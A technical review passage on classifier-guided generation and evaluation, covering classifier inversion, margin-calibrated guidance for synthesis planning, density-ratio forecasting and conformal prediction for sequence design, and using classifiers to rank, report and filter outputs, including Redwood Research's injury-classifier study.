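Methods like PPLM combine the classifier's gradient with terms that protect the quality of the text, so it is hard to tell what the classifier contributes. Bing and Shao removed those terms to study the classifier alone. Their generator has an encoder that turns a review into a code of 128 numbers, 32 for each of four attributes (sentiment, gender, type of cuisine and tense). A simple classifier, called a head, predicts each attribute from its 32 numbers. Another component uses the code to adjust every layer of the language model, which then generates the text.

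In training, the code always comes from a real review. To generate a new review, the system needs a code for the requested attributes. Classifier inversion starts from a code based on the heads' weights and adjusts it over 50 optimisation steps so that the heads predict the requested labels. The heads did predict those labels, and the training measurements showed no sign of trouble.

The text matched the requested attributes only 41 to 47% of the time across four language models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Chance is 42.5%, the average of 50% for each of the three two-way attributes and 20% for cuisine, which has five types. One output consisted of variations on "class", "kids" and "special". Others were readable but had nothing to do with restaurants. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a judge, rated none of 20 samples as fluent reviews.

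#### How far the code had moved

Bing and Shao measured how far each code was from the codes of 4,000 training reviews, scaled by how much the training codes vary. A code from a real review had a distance of about 1.0. On the two models tested, codes from inversion had distances of 3.3 and 3.7, compared with 0.5 and 0.6 for codes from the best-performing method. Distances to the ten nearest training codes showed a similar pattern, and overall the inverted codes were three to seven times as far away as codes that worked.

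This happens because inversion keeps the classifier's term in the guidance equation but drops the generator's term, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, which would pull the code back towards familiar ones. The heads are linear, so moving further in a favourable direction keeps raising their probabilities, and the loss has no minimum at a finite distance. The rest of the generator has never received codes that far out. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the inverted codes changed the layers' activations about 40 times as much as codes from real reviews did.

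To test this explanation, Bing and Shao added a penalty on the squared distance from the average training code. Apart from scale, this is the same as adding $\log p(x)$ for codes that follow a normal distribution, so it restores a rough version of the missing term. They compared it with two methods that don't use the classifier heads. The first, called the "prior", is a small network trained to predict the average code for each combination of labels. The second is a normalising flow, which learns the distribution of codes for each combination and draws one at random.

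| Source of the code | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier inversion | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Inversion with distance penalty | 57.4% | 52.8% |
| Normalising flow | 57.2% | 70.0% |
| Prior | 67.7% | 81.7% |

The penalty lifted accuracy well above chance, and on GPT-2 it reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, from about 130 to about 20. More optimisation without the penalty didn't help, as accuracy stayed within five points of chance for all twelve combinations of step size and number of steps, up to 1,000 steps. Distance from the training codes is therefore part of the problem.

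This is only part of the explanation. On GPT-2, accuracy peaked at a low penalty weight and fell from 57.4% to 48.7% as the weight rose, because a strong penalty pulls every code towards the same average whatever the request. The excess in activations was also 40-fold in the larger model but only 2.7-fold in GPT-2, yet both scored at chance. Bing and Shao can't explain this difference.

The prior does better because it averages out the effect of wording. Two reviews with the same four labels have different codes because their wording differs, and wording affected the codes more than the labels did. When Bing and Shao averaged the codes of 256 real reviews with the right labels, accuracy came within 0.4 points of the prior's.

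#### The evaluator's own errors

The outside evaluator also gave misleading scores on degraded text. One test used one combination of attributes that the generator had never seen (a negative review of an American restaurant, by a man, in the present tense). The larger model's inverted codes produced almost entirely meaningless strings of words, with a perplexity of about 1,200, yet the evaluator scored their average accuracy at 64%. It tended to label such text "negative", "male" and "present", which happened to be three of the four requested labels.

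Bing and Shao therefore use another test, which withholds half of the 40 combinations. This test appears to have the same artefact, although they call it free of it. In their results with inverted codes, the larger LLaMA model scored 50.8% on the withheld half and 34.5% on the half used in training, an average of 42.6%. An evaluator that gives the same answers regardless of the text would produce this pattern. It scores exactly 42.5% over all 40 combinations, so if it scores above that on one half, it must score equally far below it on the other. Qwen's two scores, 52.8% and 34.8%, average 43.8%. The headline figures of 41 to 47% are safer because they cover 39 of the 40 combinations.

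In a separate test, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote reviews meant to be either positive or negative, again from inverted codes. One classifier found the requested sentiment in 50.0% of them and another in 91.6%. Bing and Shao attribute the higher figure to the second classifier's tendency to label degraded text positive. But that classifier was right on 83% of the reviews meant to be negative, which this tendency can't explain. The text must have carried some trace of the requested sentiment that the first classifier missed. Neither classifier had guided the text, and only human readers could judge whether the sentiment was recognisable.

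The failure was also partial on Amazon product reviews. Inverted codes gave the right topic 20% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance, but the right sentiment 73% of the time, slightly more often than codes taken from real reviews.

The result applies to generators that receive a code through a component trained only on codes from real text. It doesn't show that all gradient guidance fails, since diffusion guidance keeps the generator's term at every step. But that term has less relative weight as $\lambda$ rises, so very strong guidance comes to resemble bare inversion. The prior scored 61.5% on the unseen combination, while the best published method scored 68.7% with the same language model.

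### When the generator's preference is too strong

Inversion fails because nothing restrains the classifier's influence. In next-token reweighting, which uses probability ratios rather than gradients, the generator can instead outweigh the classifier. *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (Laabid and Garg, 2026) studies this problem in chemistry. Its generator receives a target molecule and generates, token by token, the molecules a chemist could make it from. A classifier steers the generator towards a chosen type of reaction or a preferred starting material.

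At each step, guidance has to make a wanted token score higher than the generator's favourite. This requires

$$\lambda \log \frac{p(y \mid \text{wanted})}{p(y \mid \text{favourite})} > \log \frac{p(\text{favourite})}{p(\text{wanted})}$$

Suppose the generator gives its most likely token a probability of 0.90 and the correct token 0.09, a ratio of 10. If the classifier predicts success with a probability of 0.5 after the correct token and 0.3 after the most likely one, its ratio in favour of the correct token is only 1.67. The classifier ranks the two tokens correctly, but the generator's original choice remains more likely unless $\lambda$ is above 4.5.

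Laabid and Garg argue that ordinary cross-entropy training often leaves the classifier's ratio too small or too uncertain. In their simplified model, token $a$ is common in ordinary reactions and token $b$ is common in reactions of the wanted type. If 5% of the examples at some point in the text are of the wanted type, and each type continues with its usual token 95% of the time, the generator makes $a$ 9.5 times as likely as $b$. An exact classifier would put the probability of the wanted type at 50% after $b$ and 0.28% after $a$, a ratio of 181, which is easily enough to reverse that ordering even at $\lambda = 1$.

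That 0.28% is hard to learn because only one example in 400 combines the wanted type with token $a$. In Laabid and Garg's simulation, estimates became reliable once there were about ten such examples, which would take about 4,000 examples at the same point in the text. Reaction databases usually record a single way of making each product, so they contain far fewer.

This supports the claim that standard training can leave a classifier too weak, but not that it always does. The simplified model treats each point in the text separately, whereas a neural network also learns from similar points elsewhere. A larger $\lambda$ can also make up for a ratio that is too small, as long as the ratio favours the right token.

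#### Training for a margin

Their remedy changes the training in two ways. They create artificial failures by replacing the last token of a partial sequence with a random one, which teaches the classifier to notice single tokens. They also add a ranking loss:

$$\max\big(0,\ m + S(\text{favourite}) - S(\text{correct})\big)$$

Here $S$ is the sum of the generator's and the classifier's log-probabilities, and $m$ is the required margin. The loss is zero only when $S$ for the correct token exceeds $S$ for the generator's strongest alternative by at least $m$, so it trains the classifier on the same comparison used during guidance.

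They tested the method with a search program that plans complete routes to 190 target molecules. The program found routes for 16.8% of them without guidance, 78.4% when guided towards reaction types that chemists had specified, and 95.3% when guided towards molecules similar to specified starting materials. For 33 targets, the guided program found a route when none of the comparison methods did.

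The increase from 16.8% overstates the advantage over existing methods, since the best comparable method already reached 65.8%. The guided search also received hints about the route that the unguided search lacked, so comparing the two can't separate the benefit of margin training from the benefit of guidance in general. The rates count routes that a program judged complete, and the reactions weren't tested in a laboratory.

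Laabid and Garg also prove that, with a high enough $\lambda$, guided search will return at least one sequence that has the wanted property and that unguided search would miss. The proof assumes that the classifier scores this sequence above a fixed threshold at every step, and scores sequences without the property below a lower threshold as soon as they diverge from it. A real classifier may not manage this, because the first few tokens often don't show what the finished reaction will be. A reaction can also have the wanted property and still be chemically impossible.

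The approach should carry over to other text generators, because the inequality does not involve chemistry. Whether the approach is needed depends on the data. Ordinary training may already provide enough examples when each prompt has many recorded answers of different kinds, as with customer replies.

Despite its name, margin calibration doesn't make a classifier's probabilities match the true success rates. Artificial failures change the share of successes in the training data, and the ranking loss rewards a wide enough separation between tokens even if the probabilities are wrong. In the simplified model, a probability of 90% after token $b$ would satisfy the ranking loss just as well as the correct 50%. Such a classifier may steer well, but averaging its probabilities is not a reliable way to predict how many outputs will succeed.

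## Forecasting success before any guided output is labelled

All the estimates so far use labels on guided outputs. Customer replies are cheap to label, but a protein designer may wait months for labels. *Forecasting Labels Under Distribution-Shift for Machine-Guided Sequence Design* (Wheelock, Malina and colleagues, 2022) describes libraries of up to 100,000 designed sequences, which are slow and expensive to test. A designer would therefore like to know the success rate at each guidance strength before paying for the experiment. Usually the only labels available are for other sequences, such as random variants of a natural protein tested in an earlier experiment.

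### Covariate shift

Labels on other sequences can be enough to forecast the designs' success rate if the two groups differ only in how common each sequence is. Any given sequence must have the same distribution of labels in both groups. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

The assumption is reasonable for proteins if the laboratory runs the same test under the same conditions, because physics determines how strongly a protein binds. It is less safe for text. Raters may find "thank you so much" friendly when one reply in ten contains it, but insincere when nearly every reply does. If steering makes the phrase that common, the same reply becomes less likely to be accepted, and a forecast based on earlier labels will be too high.

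### The weighted correction

Under covariate shift, prediction-powered inference can still work with labels on other outputs, if each labelled output counts in proportion to how much more common it is among the designs. This factor is the density ratio:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{design}}(x)}{p_{\text{labelled}}(x)}$$

With $N$ unlabelled designs and $n$ labelled outputs, the forecast is

$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j)\,(y_j - \hat{y}_j)$$

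If every weight is 1, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference. The classifier must not have trained on the labelled outputs used here, because its errors on them would be unusually small.

Suppose a developer has 800 labelled customer replies from guidance strength 1 and wants to forecast the success rate at strength 4, where 92% of replies pass. Half of the labelled replies open warmly, compared with 90% of replies at strength 4.

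| | Warm opening | Other opening |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled replies | 400 | 400 |
| Classifier passes | 400 | 80 |
| Raters accept | 305 | 135 |
| Share at strength 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Share at strength 4 | 90% | 10% |
| Weight | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The classifier counts 95 successes too many among the warm openings and 55 too few among the others. Without weights, the correction is (−95 + 55)/800, or −5 points, which gives a forecast of 87%. With weights of 1.8 for the warm openings and 0.2 for the others, the correction is (1.8 × −95 + 0.2 × 55)/800, or −20 points, which gives a forecast of 72%, the true rate at strength 4.

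Weighting replies by their opening works in this example because steering changes only how often replies open warmly. If steering also made warm replies more likely to ignore a refund request, these weights would not account for the resulting failures. The full density ratio would, because it compares the probability of the complete reply, given the customer's message, before and after steering. It therefore also corrects for changes in the mix of outputs that receive the same score.

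### Effective sample size

Weighting has a cost, because the estimate depends mostly on the outputs with high weights. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

For the 800 replies, the effective sample size is about 488. It falls much further when the designs are unlike most of the labelled outputs. Suppose one kind of output makes up 99% of the labelled outputs but only 9.9% of the designs, while a second kind makes up the other 1% of the labelled outputs and 90.1% of the designs. Of 1,000 labelled outputs, 990 then have a weight of 0.1 and 10 have a weight of 90.1. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 81,190, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/81,190, or about 12.

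With 12 labels and a success rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about ±26 points. Changing one heavily weighted label from success to failure would lower the forecast by 9 points.

### Choosing settings that will succeed

*Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design* (Fannjiang and Park, 2025) uses the weighted correction to choose between ways of generating designs. The user lists the candidate configurations, each a design method with all its settings and models. For the customer replies, the list would be the five guidance strengths.

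Most projects need only some of their designs to work, so the user also sets a success criterion for the whole set, such as at least 10% of the designs binding better than the natural protein. In general, the criterion is that the average of some function $g$ of the labels must reach a target $\tau$. For a success rate, $g$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

For each configuration, the method tests the hypothesis that it misses the target. It divides the forecast's lead over the target by the standard error:

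$$z = \frac{\hat{T} - \tau}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{pred}}/N + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{err}}/n}}$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{pred}}$ is the variance of the predictions on the designs, and $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{err}}$ is the variance of the weighted errors on the labelled outputs. The p-value is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. In the example, the forecast of 72% has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A target of 65% is 3.3 standard errors below the forecast, which gives a p-value of about 0.0004. A target of 70% gives a p-value of about 0.17, which is weak evidence that strength 4 would reach that target.

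Testing many configurations makes false selections likely. If 101 configurations all fell just short of the target, testing each at the 10% level would select about ten of them. Fannjiang and Park use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 101 configurations, a configuration is selected only if its p-value is below about 0.001, so its forecast must exceed the target by about 3.1 standard errors. With five strengths, the limit is 0.02, and strength 4 passes for a target of 65%.

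If the density ratios are known, the method guarantees a probability of at least 90%, or another level the user chooses, that all selected configurations meet the criterion. The user can then pick any of them, such as the one with the most varied designs. The exact guarantee uses a more complicated p-value and an upper limit on the density ratios. The simpler p-value above has a guarantee that holds only for large samples, but Fannjiang and Park recommend it because it is faster and kept errors below the chosen level in all their experiments with known ratios.

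Under the guarantee, selecting nothing counts as correct. If the method selected a configuration in only 12% of repetitions, it could be wrong in most of those and still have an overall error rate below 10%. A selection is therefore more convincing when the method usually selects something for that target.

#### A protein with known density ratios

The first test used GB1, a protein that binds to antibodies. Researchers had already measured binding for all 160,000 variants at four of its sites, so Fannjiang and Park could look up the true result for any design. On their logarithmic scale, the natural protein scores 0. The nearly random training variants averaged −4.8, and only 0.6% of them scored above 1.

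The 101 configurations differed only in a temperature setting, and lower temperatures favoured variants with high predictions more strongly. Each configuration chose the four amino acids independently, with known probabilities, so the density ratios were known exactly. The weighted method trained its predictor on 5,000 labelled variants and held out another 5,000 for the correction, while selection by predictions alone used all 10,000 for training.

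#### RNA with estimated density ratios

The second test was to design RNA sequences, 50 nucleotides long, that bind to a target. Fannjiang and Park labelled sequences with a folding program and added a little noise to the labels. The 78 configurations combined five design algorithms, at various settings, with three kinds of predictor. Several of the algorithms alter sequences repeatedly to raise the predicted value, so the probability of a given design can't be calculated directly. The researchers instead estimated the density ratios by training a classifier to tell designs from labelled sequences.

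The table compares the methods across a range of targets for the average label. A trial counts as an error if any selected configuration misses the target, and the permitted error rate is 10%.

| Method | GB1 protein | RNA |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 100% errors for most targets | 100% errors for much of the range |
| Forecasts recalibrated without weights | 100% errors for most targets | 100% errors for much of the range |
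| Weighted correction | Below 10% for all targets | Above 10% for targets over 0.32 |
| Wheelock and colleagues, most cautious setting | Never selected anything | Few errors for targets below 0.37, no selections above |
| Wheelock and colleagues, most optimistic setting | Few errors for targets below 0.5, no selections above | Selections for more targets, but many more errors |

On GB1, the weighted method always selected something for a broad range of targets, but less often for targets above 1. It did better than selection by predictions alone, even though its predictor was trained on half as much data. The recalibrated forecasts used the same 5,000 held-out labels without weighting them, and still failed. This supports the earlier conclusion that calibration on ordinary outputs may not hold for guided ones.

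Fannjiang and Park trained the predictor for the predictions-only method once on GB1, then drew a million designs from each configuration in each of ten trials. With so many designs, the average prediction hardly varies between trials, so the 100% error rates mostly reflect one predictor's bias rather than ten independent failures. The error rate also doesn't measure how far a configuration falls short of the target. On GB1, the configurations selected by predictions alone could fall considerably short. On RNA, the weighted method failed more often than permitted, but its failures were usually close to the target.

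On GB1, estimated ratios gave results similar to those with known ratios. But the guarantee no longer applies when the ratios are estimated, and in the RNA test the error rate was above the permitted level even with 5,000 held-out labels.

### Forecasting a whole library

Wheelock and colleagues forecast the distribution of labels in a library, especially for its best sequences. They assume that each sequence either works or is broken, for example because the protein doesn't fold. They therefore model each sequence's possible labels as two bell curves, one for each case.

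The method first fits the relationship between predictions and labels on the training data. For each new design, the fit gives the probability that it works and the mean and spread of both curves. The method then simulates the library many times, drawing a label for every design each time. If 95% of the simulated libraries contain between 40 and 70 sequences above some threshold, that range is the forecast.

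Fitted averages can't exceed the highest labels in the training data, but design often aims to exceed them. Wheelock and colleagues therefore let the user mix in some of the predictor's original, uncalibrated value. They also adjust for the number of changes from the natural sequence, since heavily altered proteins are more likely to be broken. The user must judge how far to trust the original predictions, and the comparison by Fannjiang and Park shows how much the forecasts depend on that choice.

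Wheelock and colleagues tested the method on simulated RNA and three sets of real protein measurements. The method described the best sequences better than the average of several predictors. On most datasets, the plain average severely underpredicted the number of top performers, which is the opposite of the usual error after guidance. The test design caused part of this underprediction on two of the protein datasets, GB1 and a fluorescent protein, because it put most of the high-scoring sequences in the test set. A predictor trained mainly on poor sequences will tend to underrate sequences that the researchers picked for their good results.

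The third protein dataset, on the shell of a virus, is closer to real use because its second experiment used sequences designed by models trained on the first. Forecasts of the top scores were highly accurate on this dataset. On GB1, the forecasts moved in the right direction, but the true counts rarely fell within the predicted ranges.

### A range for one design

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a range of plausible labels for a single design. Conformal prediction builds such ranges from a model's errors on labelled examples. If 90% of these errors are smaller than 0.3, the range is roughly the prediction plus or minus 0.3. The basic version assumes the new example comes from the same source as the labelled ones, while versions for covariate shift weight the errors by density ratios.

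In design, the labels that trained the predictor also influence which sequences it proposes. If one training protein's measurement was too high by chance, the predictor may steer the search towards similar proteins. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift.

They account for it with weights based on what the design algorithm would have done with different training data. To weight one training protein, the method removes it, adds the new design with an assumed label, and calculates how likely the algorithm would then have been to propose the removed protein. It repeats this for every training protein and every assumed label, and the range contains the labels that fit the weighted errors. This can take a lot of computation, and it requires the algorithm's probabilities for each altered training set. Fannjiang and Park avoid the problem by using labels that played no part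 in training.

The range contains the true label at least 90% of the time, for any predictor and any number of training examples. But this rate is an average over repeated draws of training data and designs, and the guarantee doesn't apply to designs chosen because of their ranges. Suppose 900 of 1,000 ranges contain the true label. An engineer who orders only the 50 proteins with the most promising ranges may pick many of the 100 whose ranges miss it, for the same reason that the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.

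A guarantee for single designs is also hard to turn into one for a set. Fannjiang and Park tried this with a conformal method that needs lower limits that hold for every design at once, and it never selected anything. With 78 configurations of 50,000 designs each, a total error rate of 10% leaves each design an error rate of about one in 39 million. A few thousand labels are too few to give a useful limit at that error rate.

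| Method | Applies to | Promise | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted correction | The average result of a set | All selected configurations meet the target, with 90% probability | Known density ratios and held-out labels |
| Library forecast | The spread of results in a set | No proven guarantee | Patterns in the training data also hold for the designs |
| Conformal prediction under feedback | One design | The range contains the label 90% of the time on average | Known design probabilities, including for altered training data |

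All three methods also assume that a sequence's distribution of labels stays the same, at least after the library forecast accounts for predictions and the number of changes.

### Designs unlike anything with a label

Weighting cannot help if some designs had no chance of appearing among the labelled outputs, because the density ratio then divides by zero. Wheelock and colleagues point out that this problem and the need to know the probabilities rule out the conformal method for most existing libraries. Fannjiang and Listgarten give the extreme example of a protein meant to catalyse a reaction that no known protein catalyses.

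The labelled sample may contain nothing like a given design, even when every design had some chance of being sampled. The labelled RNA sequences had an 8% chance of mutation at each of 50 positions, or four mutations on average. Only about one in 190,000 such sequences has 15 or more mutations, so 5,000 labels would provide almost no information about designs with that many.

A weighted forecast can then look more certain than it is. Suppose 90% of the designs are of a kind that makes up only 0.1% of the labelled distribution. A sample of 1,000 labelled outputs has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind. If it contains none, every labelled output has a weight of about 0.1, and because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 1,000. The correction is only about a tenth of the error on ordinary outputs, so the forecast is close to the uncorrected prediction and has a small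 standard error.

The average weight reveals this problem, because it should be close to 1 and is 0.1 here. Fannjiang and Park expect their method to select nothing when the designs are too far from the labelled data, because a few very large weights would inflate the standard error. With the simpler p-value, this safeguard fails if the sample contains none of the large weights. A classifier that separates designs from labelled outputs almost perfectly causes the same failure, because it estimates weights close to zero for the labelled outputs.

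#### Distribution-shift scores

Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the training set*, use such a classifier as a warning instead of a correction. They train it to distinguish the predictor's training sequences from the designs, which requires no labels on the designs. If it saw equal numbers of each and gives a sequence a probability $\rho$ of being a design, the estimated density ratio is

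$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

A probability of 0.9 means the sequence is about nine times as likely among the designs as in the training data. A high ratio suggests the predictor had few similar examples to learn from.

Damani and colleagues tested these scores on the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. A search algorithm started from nine sequences and ran for 15 rounds, improving the virus's predicted ability to deliver genes into cells. The researchers then measured about 5,000 sequences from all stages of the search. The predictor was accurate on held-out training data, but its error rose sharply as the search went on. In the later rounds, most designs could not form a working virus, although all of them had passed a check by a second predictor.

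The shift scores rose with the error. They also separated working from broken viruses better than disagreement among several predictors, a common alternative. The researchers removed the designs with the highest shift scores, then took the 100 designs with the best predictions from the rest. The best virus in that group was closer to the best in the whole experiment than the one they got when they filtered by disagreement. The result depended on the cutoff, which a designer would have to choose without seeing the measurements.

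A high shift score means that a prediction may be wrong, but doesn't measure the size or direction of the error. Wheelock and colleagues compared the predictors' scores on training and test sequences using a statistic that runs from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). It was 0.96 for GB1, where the forecast was poor, and 0.33 for the virus shell, where it was good. But it was also high, at 0.89, for the fluorescent protein, where the forecasts of the top scores were highly accurate, and across ten RNA designs it had no clear relationship with accuracy. A high shift score is therefore a reason to test a small batch of designs first, although the designs may still succeed.

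### Density ratios for text

The density ratio is easier to calculate for language models. Fannjiang and Park note that a developer can calculate the probability of a design from an autoregressive generator, which produces a sequence one element at a time. They are discussing protein sequences, but most language models work the same way. The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so a developer with access to the model before and after training can calculate the density ratio for each labelled reply. The method also works with relative probabilities if the developer divides the weighted sum of errors by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, but the average weight then no longer serves as a check.

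The ratios can be known and still not be useful, because small differences multiply over a long text. If training makes each token of a 100-token reply 5% more likely, the reply's weight is about 131, compared with about 0.006 if each token becomes 5% less likely. A few replies could then outweigh all the others. Many systems also never sample very unlikely tokens, so the steered generator may write replies the original could not have produced. Fannjiang and Park tested their method only on protein and RNA, so its accuracy on text is unknown.

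For best-of-N sampling, the weights don't require token probabilities at all. Let $u$ be the share of ordinary replies to the same prompt that score lower than a given reply. If no scores tie, the reply's density ratio is

$$w = N u^{N-1}$$

With ten candidates, a reply at the top has a weight of 10, and one in the middle has a weight of about 0.02. The developer can estimate $u$ by scoring more unlabelled replies to each prompt.

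With $n$ labels on ordinary replies and $N$ candidates, the effective sample size is about $n(2N-1)/N^2$. For 1,000 labels, this is 190 with ten candidates but only 20 with a hundred. With a hundred candidates, a developer could learn about as much by having raters label 20 of the selected replies, which takes little time for text.

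## Deciding what a classifier may be used for

A classifier can be fit for one use and unfit for another because each use depends on a different property, so each needs its own evidence. At strength 4, the customer-reply classifier overpredicts success by 20 points, which makes its pass rate unsuitable to report as a success rate. The classifier may still rank two generators correctly or remove some bad replies.

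| Use | What has to hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | The classifier's errors are similar for all the systems, or small compared with the differences between them | Human ratings of outputs from the same systems |
| Reporting a success rate | The evaluator knows the size of the bias | Labels on a random sample of the outputs that the rate describes |
| Filtering outputs | Passing outputs succeed more often than failing ones, and the filter discards few good outputs that matter | Labels on both groups, and quality ratings of what remains |
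| Steering or training a generator | Stronger guidance raises the true success rate | Labels on guided outputs at several strengths |

### Ranking systems

A biased classifier can rank generators correctly if its bias is the same for all of them. Suppose generator A succeeds 70% of the time and generator B succeeds 60% of the time. If the classifier has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2 on both, their pass rates are 69% and 62%, so A comes first. But if B's bad outputs are cheerful and this raises the classifier's false positive rate on B to 0.4, B's pass rate rises to 70% and B comes first.

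Zheng and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that imperfect classifiers can rank models well. Each of six language models wrote 1,000 replies to hate speech. Half the requests asked for factual content, for example, and half asked for replies without it. The classifiers' labels determined each model's score for following the requests. Two experts labelled 100 replies from each model for each attribute. The classifiers' rankings agreed closely with the experts' for hypocrisy, as the first section reported, and for factual content (a Kendall's τ of 0.87) and denouncing hate (0.97). The agreement was not statistically significant for empathy or the writer's stance.

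To reduce bias, Zheng and colleagues balanced requests that ask for the attribute with requests that don't. A classifier that detects the attribute too often can give a model undeserved credit on the first kind of request and deny it deserved credit on the second. These errors can partly offset each other, but they don't generally cancel out. For example, a model that always does as asked can lose credit through these errors but can't gain any.

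Six models form 15 pairs, and a τ of 0.87 means that the classifier ordered 14 of them correctly. If it had reversed two pairs, τ would still have been 0.73, but with so few models the exact p-value would have been 0.056, just short of significance. A classifier can therefore fail the test whether its ranking is nearly correct or useless. The confidence intervals for empathy and stance were wide enough to include zero.

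For those two attributes, Zheng and colleagues looked for substitutes among classifiers trained on one annotator's labels, and found some that agreed with the experts. Testing five candidates per attribute made it more likely that at least one would pass by luck. Agreement among the classifiers was a poor indicator of agreement with the experts. On factual content, the five classifiers tended to rank a larger set of 15 models in similar orders, but only two of them passed the comparison with experts.

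The study concludes that about 100 labels per model are enough, because rankings based on random subsets of 75 or 90 labels varied little. Subsets that large share most of their labels, so rankings based on fresh samples would probably vary more.

#### When the ranking fails

*Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, a 2018 paper on changing the style of sentences, compared seven systems on three datasets. The correlation between the classifier's ranking and people's ratings of the attribute was 0.99 for Yelp reviews, 0.98 for image captions and −0.04 for Amazon reviews. On Amazon, the system that people rated highest (3.4 out of 5) ranked fifth by the classifier's pass rate, at 48.0%. The system with the highest pass rate, 74.1%, received a rating of only 2.9 from people.

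The paper's explanation is that some kinds of product on Amazon receive mostly positive or mostly negative reviews, so the classifier learned to associate the product with the sentiment. It then had to judge negative sentences about products that people usually praise. This should lower pass rates most for systems that keep the product's name and details. The two systems that people rated highest for keeping the content had low pass rates (45.6% and 48.0%), and the system rated lowest had the highest pass rate. But a third system kept nearly as much content and passed 68.7% of the time, so this can't be the whole explanation.

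The Amazon systems were also harder to separate because people's average ratings ranged only from 2.8 to 3.4, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 on Yelp. Smaller differences in the classifier's errors could therefore change their ranking. But the captions had a range of only 0.9 points and a correlation of 0.98, which suggests that a narrow range does little harm when the errors are similar.

Steering with a classifier can also make its errors differ between systems. None of the classifiers in Zheng and colleagues' study had guided the models they ranked. In the customer-reply example, the pass rate ranks steering strength 5 above three strengths with better outputs. An evaluator comparing steered systems should therefore check the classifier's ranking on steered outputs, or choose a classifier that wasn't used for steering and check its ranking instead.

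### Reporting a success rate

A classifier that ranks systems well may still give an inaccurate success rate. On Yelp, where the rankings agreed almost perfectly, the classifier passed 88.7% of the outputs from the best system in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*. People judged 29% of that system's outputs successful, meaning they rated them 4 or 5 on grammar, content preservation and the attribute. Much of the difference comes from the first two criteria, which the classifier never assessed, but 88.7% still overstates the share of usable sentences.

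To report a success rate, the evaluator needs labels on a random sample of the outputs in question, at the guidance strength in use. For the customer replies at strength 4, the evaluator would report the tuned estimate of 72%, with its margin of about 6 points. Without such labels, the evaluator can still publish the 92% if they call it a pass rate and name the classifier.

### Filtering outputs

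A classifier doesn't need accurate probabilities to be useful as a filter. In the labelled sample of 200 replies at strength 4, raters accepted 77% of the replies that passed the filter and 20% of those that failed. Discarding the failing replies raises the success rate from 71% to about 77% and loses only 4 of the 142 good replies. The classifier is therefore worth using as a filter, although it removes only 16 of the 58 bad replies.

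When failures are serious, the filter has to be much stricter, and the main question is how many good outputs it can reject before quality suffers. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, measured this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022). A language model received three sentences of fan fiction and added a fourth. A classifier estimated how likely each new sentence was to introduce or worsen an injury, and the system kept generating sentences until one scored below a threshold.

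#### Comparing quality at different thresholds

Contractors compared pairs of unfiltered sentences written for the same opening and chose the better one, with a tie counting as half a win. The researchers could use the same comparisons to test any threshold by keeping only the sentences it would accept and calculating how often those beat an unfiltered sentence. A rate of 50% means filtering leaves quality unchanged. They chose the strictest threshold that kept the lower end of the 95% interval above 48%.

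The resulting thresholds rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2%, which excluded about 30% of randomly drawn sentences. In use, the system rejected 50 to 60% of what it drew, because openings that tend to lead to injuries need more attempts. A new test on 5,000 openings confirmed that the loss of quality was negligible. Raters preferred the filtered sentence 49.3% of the time, with a margin of 0.7 points. For four of the openings, the system found no acceptable sentence in 100 attempts.

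Strict filtering did little harm to the quality of the stories because a story can continue in many ways, so the system could reject a quarter of the harmless sentences and still find a good one. Ziegler and colleagues warn that other tasks may be harder, and note that they didn't test longer stories built one sentence at a time. In customer service, a question about a refund may have only one correct answer, and a strict filter could remove the replies that give it.

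#### The failure rate on ordinary text

To measure how often injuries still got past the filter, Ziegler and colleagues had people label 100,033 new sentences from ordinary openings. People labeled 2,447 (2.4%) as describing an injury, and the first classifier missed two of them. The team weighted each opening by how many attempts it would need, because the filtered system eventually produces a sentence for nearly every opening, including the difficult ones. The estimated failure rate after filtering was 0.003%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.007%.

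This rate is uncertain even with 100,000 labels. Two observed misses are compatible with an expected number from about 0.2 to 7, so by a simple count of the accepted sentences, the true rate could be as high as 0.01%. Ziegler and colleagues also think their interval is probably too narrow, because the sample may not include a few failures on openings with large weights.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* later judged the project more harshly and called the tone of the original announcement too positive. The project had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, but random sampling still found failures. Further training on difficult examples had not reduced the failure rate on ordinary text, although with only two or three misses per classifier, the test could hardly have detected an improvement. The measurements support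 using such a classifier to remove nearly all injuries from ordinary text, but not relying on it where a single failure is unacceptable.

#### Searching behind a filter

Redwood's system returned the first sentence that passed its filter. A system that instead collects many passing outputs and picks the one with the highest score is more likely to pick one that the filter passed by mistake. In the robot experiments by Khattar and colleagues, a wider search with noisy object positions selected more unsafe movements that the scoring simulator had predicted to be safe, and that a filter based on the same predictions would have passed. A wider search also raised the number of these movements from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly.

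### Steering or training a generator

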